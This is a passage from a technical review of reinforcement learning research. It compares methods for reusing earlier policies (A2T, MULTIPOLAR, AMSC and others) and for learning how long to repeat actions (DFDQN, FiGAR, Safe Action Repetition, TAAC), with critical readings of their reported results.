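A2T beat learning from scratch on three tasks and did worse on the other three. The loss is within the margin of error on CartPole, borderline on Acrobot and clear on Ant. It was also clear on Acrobot halfway through training, when A2T averaged −201 and learning from scratch averaged −164. These losses are negative transfer as the A2T paper defines it.

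Barekatain and colleagues blame the attention network, which nearly doubled the number of parameters to train, and the use of a single weight per source, which only allows averages of the available actions. Their own method, MULTIPOLAR, gives each component of each source's action its own weight, doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, and adds a correction from a new network. Its weights are the same in every state. Barekatain and colleagues argue that a heavier leg or a longer pole changes the right action everywhere, so choosing state by state helps little. That argument doesn't apply to the forehand and backhand experts, which are good in different places. For the comparison, they also had to adapt A2T to continuous actions and to sources that output a single action instead of probabilities.

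Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, used the Q-value version to search for failures in autonomous systems. In one of their tests, the agent controls a simulated pedestrian and looks for likely movements that make a self-driving car hit the pedestrian. Engineers have to repeat such searches for every new version of a car, so solutions for earlier versions are natural sources. When each version was an improvement on the last, A2T cut the training needed to match a search trained from scratch, by half on some grid-world tasks and by more than 90% on some driving tasks. A2T also had better initial performance, which shows that roughly equal starting weights can help when the sources are related to the target.

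A2T did less well on grid-world systems that were equally capable but failed in different ways. It often ended up performing better than learning from scratch but took longer to reach the level that learning from scratch achieved, so whether this counts as negative transfer depends on the measure. Corso and Kochenderfer illustrate the difficulty using a grid whose rewards mirror those of the source task. The old policy is wrong in every state, so no set of weights can make it useful, although flipping the map would make it perfect. They added a learned linear transformation before and after each source, and the new version needed up to 50% fewer steps than learning from scratch. Their attention network was also small, with one hidden layer of 16 units, so A2T does not inherently require the doubling of parameters seen in the MULTIPOLAR tests.

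### Later ways to reuse several policies

Later methods differ mainly in how they choose a source. *Context-Aware Policy Reuse* (2018) trains the agent to pick one source, follow it for a while and decide when to stop, whereas A2T blends all sources at every step. *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chiu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) keeps the attention but matches each state against a learned description of each policy, which lets a user rearrange the set of policies freely. *IOB* (2023) selects a source without training any extra components, on the grounds that they can make learning unstable or require many more samples. It also shows that imitating the selected policy is guaranteed to improve learning, a guarantee that A2T lacks.

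Verma, Nallarasan and Ravindran tried to remove A2T's requirement that tasks share states and actions. Their method, GATN, translates states from different tasks into a common representation and selects a few sources per episode. They report that GATN scored 18.5 on Pong, against 17.2 for A2T and 15.8 for progressive networks, and trained in 25% less time than A2T. The evidence is thin. The paper describes a translation between states but none between actions. It also lists plain DQN as a baseline on a walking robot with continuous torques, which DQN can't control without changes that the paper doesn't mention.

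Some recent methods estimate how similar the tasks are instead of learning the weights by trial and error. *FAST* (2025) picks the policy of the most similar earlier task. Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, argue that learned weights may settle too late to speed up early learning, and that sparse rewards give little early sign that a source is harmful. Their method, AMSC, starts each task with no sources, so harmful ones can't interfere in the early phase, when A2T has no protection against them. Once it has collected some experience, AMSC compares the new task with the old ones and gives the dissimilar ones a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax can't do.

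On 16 navigation tasks with sparse rewards, AMSC's performance during training averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for learning from scratch. CompoNet, which learns to combine the outputs of earlier policies much as A2T does, showed negative transfer on the same tasks. On a set of robot control tasks, however, weights based on similarity did worse than learned weights. Weighting by similarity can't help if nothing in the library is related to the new task. The review *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reuse works best when source and target share meaningful structure.

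Negative transfer is also a problem when an agent learns only from recorded data. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), using every source made the final policy materially worse than using none in 8 to 21 of 30 runs, depending on the amount of target data. Selecting sources reduced this to 0 to 8 runs. Q-values that were more accurate on average did not always give a better policy, because the agent's choice depends on which action ranks highest. A2T's Q-value version trains its attention network to reduce the error in the mixed values, which likewise does not guarantee a better policy.

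## Action repetition: letting the agent decide how long to act

EPOpt changes the simulators that an agent trains on, and A2T lets it draw on earlier solutions. DFDQN, DAR and FiGAR change how often the agent makes a decision, without changing the task. None of the three is robust to unexpected events that happen while the agent is repeating an action.

### Why repeating an action can help

DQN repeats each action for a fixed number of frames, called the frame skip, mainly to save computation. Longer skips also raise scores in games such as Seaquest, but the reason is less obvious, because an agent that decides on every frame can choose the same action again. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) identified the benefits and drawbacks of longer skips in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*.

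The cost depends on what they call the price of inertia:

Δ = max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, aa) ]

Here Q(s, aa) is the return from taking action a twice and acting optimally afterwards, and the maximum runs over all states and actions. Δ is small if the agent can easily undo an extra repetition, and large if an extra step can take it over a cliff. With a skip of d steps, the best achievable return falls by at most Δ(1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ)).

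Repeating actions helps because the agent makes fewer decisions based on faulty estimates. If its action values are wrong by up to ε, always choosing the action with the highest value lowers its expected return by at most 2εγᵈ / (1 − γᵈ), compared with the best policy that uses the same skip d. For γ = 0.99, this limit is 198ε when the agent decides at every step, 49ε with a skip of 4 and 9ε with a skip of 20. A moderate skip therefore tends to work best when the estimates are poor and an extra repetition does little harm. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, a skip of 3 gave the best results after 8,000 episodes.

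### DFDQN and DAR: a short and a long version of every action

DFDQN lets the agent choose between two frame skips, because no single skip suits every moment of a game. It doubles the outputs of a DQN, giving each action a 4-frame version and a 20-frame version. In Seaquest, the network outputs 36 values instead of 18, and the agent picks the highest as usual. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also doubled the last hidden layer to 1,024 units and lengthened the initial period of exploration. They compared DFDQN with a DQN of the same width, which they trained themselves, and with published scores for the ordinary 512-unit version. Both DQNs used a skip of 4.

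| Game | DQN, 512 units | DQN, 1,024 units | DFDQN, 1,024 units | Share of decisions using 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5860 | 5450 | 10458 | 70% |
| Space Invaders | 1692 | 1189 | 2796 | 79% |
| Alien | 1620 | 2085 | 3114 | 71% |

The extra width doesn't explain the gains, since the wider DQN did worse than the narrow one on two of the three games. DFDQN scored 49% to 78% more than the better DQN in each row.

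The comparison also favours DFDQN because training lasted for a set number of decisions, and the trained Seaquest agent averaged about 15 frames per decision. By the end of training, it was getting nearly four times as much play per decision as the DQN. But the extra play can't fully explain its higher score, because a DQN with a fixed skip of 20 got even more and scored only 1707. The Seaquest agent spent about 92% of its playing time in long actions, but the shorter actions in the other 8% evidently mattered a great deal.

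Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that DAR improved scores on relatively hard Atari games whichever learning algorithm they started from. Their motivation was partly practical, because a system such as a self-driving car has to respond in real time and making fewer decisions takes less computation.

Duplicating the outputs is simple but wasteful. "Up for 4 frames" and "up for 20 frames" have identical effects for the first four frames, yet the network learns their values separately, as *Supplementary for TempoRL* points out. Someone also has to choose both durations in advance, and a bad choice can hurt performance. In the TempoRL team's experiments, DAR with durations of 1 and 10 steps never learned to play Pong properly, which they attributed to the choice of durations. On BeamRider, a shooting game, it learned faster than DQN at first, but then it began to rely on the long actions,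 its score dropped, and it finished worst of the methods tested.

### FiGAR: a separate output for duration

The DFDQN paper ended with a sketch of a network that would output a duration alongside the action. In *Learning to Repeat*, Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017) developed this into FiGAR (Fine Grained Action Repetition). At each decision step, one part of the policy gives probabilities for the actions and another for the durations, usually 1 to 30 steps. The agent samples an action and a duration, repeats the action for that many steps and then decides again. With 18 actions and 30 durations, this takes 18 + 30 = 48 outputs, whereas DFDQN's approach would need one for every combination, or 18 × 30 = 540.

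Both parts learn from the same signal. In the A3C version, training increases

(log π(a | s) + log π(x | s)) A(s, a, x)

where x is the duration and A(s, a, x) measures how much better the result was than the critic had estimated. If holding "up" for 12 steps turns out well, both "up" and 12 become more likely in that state. FiGAR can extend any algorithm that keeps an explicit policy.

FiGAR keeps its network small by drawing the action and the duration independently, which limits the policies it can represent. Suppose a submarine should either go up for 20 frames or fire for 1, and the agent has not settled on either. A network with 540 outputs could give each of these two combinations a probability of one half. FiGAR can only give one half to each action and one half to each duration, so half the time the agent goes up for 1 frame or fires for 20. FiGAR can represent any single combination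 exactly, so the restriction matters most during exploration. *TempoRL* removes this restriction by choosing the action first and then a duration that depends on it.

### FiGAR's results on Atari

Sharma's team compared FiGAR with A3C on 33 Atari games. A3C repeated every action for four frames and trained for 100 million decisions. FiGAR used a fixed repetition for its first 20 million decisions, then learned actions and durations together for the next 80 million. FiGAR scored higher on 26 games. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses. Its fourth column gives FiGAR's score when the team switched off the learned durations after training and had the agent choose a new action on every frame.

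| Game | A3C | FiGAR | FiGAR, durations off | Average repetition (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 0.77 | 708 | 941 | 2.7 |
| Seaquest | 2,800 | 18,077 | 18,324 | 5.3 |
| Asterix | 2,364 | 11,949 | 780 | 4.2 |
| Freeway | 17.7 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 14.3 |
| Pong | 19.5 | 20.3 | −21 | 12.3 |
| Demon Attack | 26,743 | 7,499 | 6,661 | 8.6 |
| Road Runner | 59,540 | 22,907 | 23,560 | 1.3 |

The paper's most striking result is on Enduro, a racing game, where FiGAR scored more than 900 times as high as A3C, a ratio that large only because A3C had learned almost nothing. FiGAR also did better on Enduro with its durations switched off, so repetition wasn't helping the trained agent. Repetition may have helped the agent explore during training, or the benefit may have come from finer control, since FiGAR held each action for fewer than four frames on average, while A3C always held it for four.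 An ICLR reviewer suggested that A3C would probably improve with a shorter fixed skip, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

FiGAR and A3C again trained for equal numbers of decisions but unequal amounts of play. When FiGAR's finished policy sampled its durations, as it does in training, it averaged 14.6 frames per decision in Freeway and 1.6 in Road Runner. Towards the end of training, each of its decisions covered over three times as many frames as A3C's in Freeway and less than half as many in Road Runner. This may explain part of FiGAR's win in Freeway and part of its loss in Road Runner, but it can't explain the loss in Demon Attack, where FiGAR trained on more play than A3C and still scored far less.

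Some of the 26 wins are also small, and in six of them, including Alien and Centipede, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals cover variation between test episodes but not between training runs, which is often larger. The team told the reviewers that it could not do more runs because the experiments had already taken nearly three months. Better evidence is that FiGAR beat A3C on Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix with each of six sets of durations, including one made up only of prime numbers.

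Rajeswaran, EPOpt's first author, suggested the test with durations switched off in a public comment during the paper's review. Scores fell in 24 of the 33 games, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the learned durations were important. They are important to the finished agent, but the test is harsh because FiGAR's network takes in the frames from its last four decisions. In Pong, those frames are typically about a dozen frames apart. With durations off, the network suddenly has to play from consecutive frames. The lower scores therefore don't show that learned durations are better than a well-chosen fixed skip.

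### MuJoCo and the racing simulator

The results on continuous control are weaker. The table gives the average return on five MuJoCo tasks, using TRPO with and without FiGAR.

| Task | TRPO | FiGAR | FiGAR's average repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −162 | 947 | 28.35 |
| Hopper | 3398 | 3039 | 1.00 |
| Inverted pendulum | 972 | 1000 | 1.00 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8328 | 8712 | 1.01 |
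| Swimmer | 365 | 337 | 10.51 |

FiGAR scored higher than TRPO on three of the five tasks. On the two pendulum tasks, its final policy almost never repeated an action, so any benefit must have come from training, the extra network or chance. On Ant, the TRPO baseline failed to learn, and Rajeswaran commented that both methods scored too low there. He thought it "a stretch" to say that FiGAR outperformed TRPO. The swimmer result is more useful because FiGAR made less than a tenth as many decisions as TRPO, while its return was about 7% lower.

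In TORCS, a car racing simulator, the agent controls steering, acceleration and braking. FiGAR with DDPG scored 557,930, compared with 59,520 for DDPG alone, mostly because it completed all 20 laps while DDPG completed 2. As with Ant, the size of the gain depends heavily on how badly the baseline did. Sharma and colleagues also observed that FiGAR drove more smoothly.

### Learned durations against fixed ones

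Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea on a defender in simulated two-against-two soccer. They used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and let a FiGAR-style version choose among durations from 1 to 64 steps. This version learned, but after 50,000 episodes it was still well behind the same algorithm with a fixed skip of 32. The fixed-skip defender also outperformed one from Helios, a team that had won the RoboCup robot soccer competition twice. A defender that decided at every step improved only modestly on random play. Most of the benefit here came from repeating actions for a long time, and learning when to do so added difficulty. But the FiGAR-style version learned a separate value for each combination of action and duration, so the experiment did not test FiGAR's two-part policy.

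The TempoRL paper tested FiGAR's policy with DDPG on a pendulum task. With at most two repetitions, FiGAR was slightly slower than plain DDPG. As the maximum rose, it came to prefer long repetitions everywhere and learned worse policies. The higher maximum hardly affected TempoRL, which roughly halved the number of decisions. It also learns more from each repetition. When an action is held for three steps, TempoRL learns from the full repetition, both two-step repetitions within it and the three single steps.

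### Repetitions that cannot stop

Once a FiGAR agent has chosen a duration, it repeats the action for that whole time. At 60 frames a second, a 20-frame repetition lasts a third of a second, and FiGAR's maximum of 30 frames lasts half a second. If an enemy appears at a random moment during a 20-frame repetition, the agent must wait a sixth of a second on average before its next decision.

Being unable to interrupt a repeated action does little harm in a predictable game. In Freeway, the agent learns how fast the cars move and crosses between them in a few long moves. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that Atari, MuJoCo and TORCS are largely deterministic and that less predictable environments would require a way to stop. They proposed adding stop actions but left this to future work. An agent can learn to choose short durations where danger is likely, but if danger can arise at any time,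 it must always choose short durations and loses the benefit of repetition.

Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the duration with a condition. Their policy outputs an action and a radius u. The agent repeats the action for as long as

D(s, s₀) ≤ u

where s₀ is the state in which it chose the action, s is the current state and D is the average difference between their components after rescaling. They call the states within the radius the safe region. Suppose the state has four components and u is 0.4. If a sudden push changes one velocity by 2 units, the average difference jumps to at least 0.5 and the agent decides again at the next time step. Under FiGAR, it would continue as if nothing had happened.

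Park and colleagues show the advantage in an artificial task called AlertThenOff. At a random moment the state changes from "normal" to "alerted", and the agent must press a switch within a short window. Pressing too early or too late brings a large penalty. An agent that picks durations in advance can never choose one longer than the window, because the alert might come just after it has decided. If the window is a hundredth of the episode, it needs at least 100 decisions. Safe Action Repetition can draw a region that contains "normal" but not "alerted", so it needs only two decisions.

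The number of decisions also affects learning. In a policy gradient update, each decision contributes a random term, and all of these terms are multiplied by the same noisy return. In AlertThenOff the variance of the update is therefore about 100 in the first case and 2 in the second. As the window shrinks towards zero, the first figure grows without limit while the second stays at 2. Park and colleagues prove a more general result for ordinary policies that decide at every time step:

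variance ≥ Tc / (δσ²)

Here T is the length of the episode, δ is the time between decisions, σ² is the smallest variance of the random noise in the policy's actions, and c is a lower limit on how much chance events in the environment make the return vary. Halving the time between decisions doubles the bound. The theorem covers the basic update without a baseline, but Park and colleagues expect the problem to persist with one.

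They compared Safe Action Repetition with FiGAR-C, their own version of FiGAR that picks a duration in seconds, on eight MuJoCo tasks including the hopper, half-cheetah and ant. Both methods had the same maximum duration. In the deterministic versions, Safe Action Repetition matched or outperformed FiGAR-C on most tasks. They then made the tasks unpredictable by adding random pushes, stronger pushes that the agent could sense, or noise in the agent's actions. Safe Action Repetition outperformed FiGAR-C on most of these too, often by a wide margin. The gap was larger under disturbance, as one would expect if the ability to stop is the main advantage. Each comparison used eight training runs.

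The agent must still read the state at every time step to check whether it has left the region, so the method reduces the number of decisions but not the amount of sensing. It also needs a meaningful measure of distance between states. Joint angles and velocities provide one, but Park and colleagues warn that their measure may not work for images. On an Atari screen, for example, a new bullet may be the most important thing in the picture but changes only a few pixels.

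### Later work on stopping and repeating

One of FiGAR's ICLR reviewers asked whether the agent could decide at every time step to stick with its current action. In 2021, Yu, Xu and Zhang built such an algorithm, TAAC (temporally abstract actor-critic). At each step the actor proposes a new action, and a second policy chooses between it and the previous one. Because this comes after the proposal, the choice can depend on the specific action proposed, which FiGAR's duration output can't. The agent can react immediately, but it must run its networks at every step, so it loses the computational saving.

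All of these methods repeat or replace an action as a whole. In *Select before Act*, Nie, Fu and Gao (2025) argue that this makes control inflexible when an action has several components. A walking robot, for example, might need to hold the torque at one knee while adjusting the other, so their method handles repetition separately for each component. Interest has also spread to agents that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. In *Adaptive Action Repetition for Long-Horizon Agents*, Turaga (2026) describes a small experiment on repetition in this setting, motivated by the resources needed to reassess at every step.

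Ravindran returned to the problem in 2025 with two new co-authors, Verma and Nallarasan. *Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines a DQN with a separate module that chooses how long to repeat each action, up to 20 frames. The module's reward is the action value after the repetition minus the action value before it. This leaves out the points scored during the repetition, so a long action that collects most of the available points could earn the module a negative reward.

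Verma and colleagues report a score of 2300 on Seaquest, against 2000 for DFDQN. But DFDQN scored 10,458 in its original paper, and they say they followed the original setup. The shares of short, medium and long durations they list for Seaquest also add up to 110%. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the results are poor evidence that the new method improves on DFDQN. The new method doesn't let the agent interrupt a repetition either. Verma and colleagues leave that to future work, as the FiGAR team did eight years earlier.
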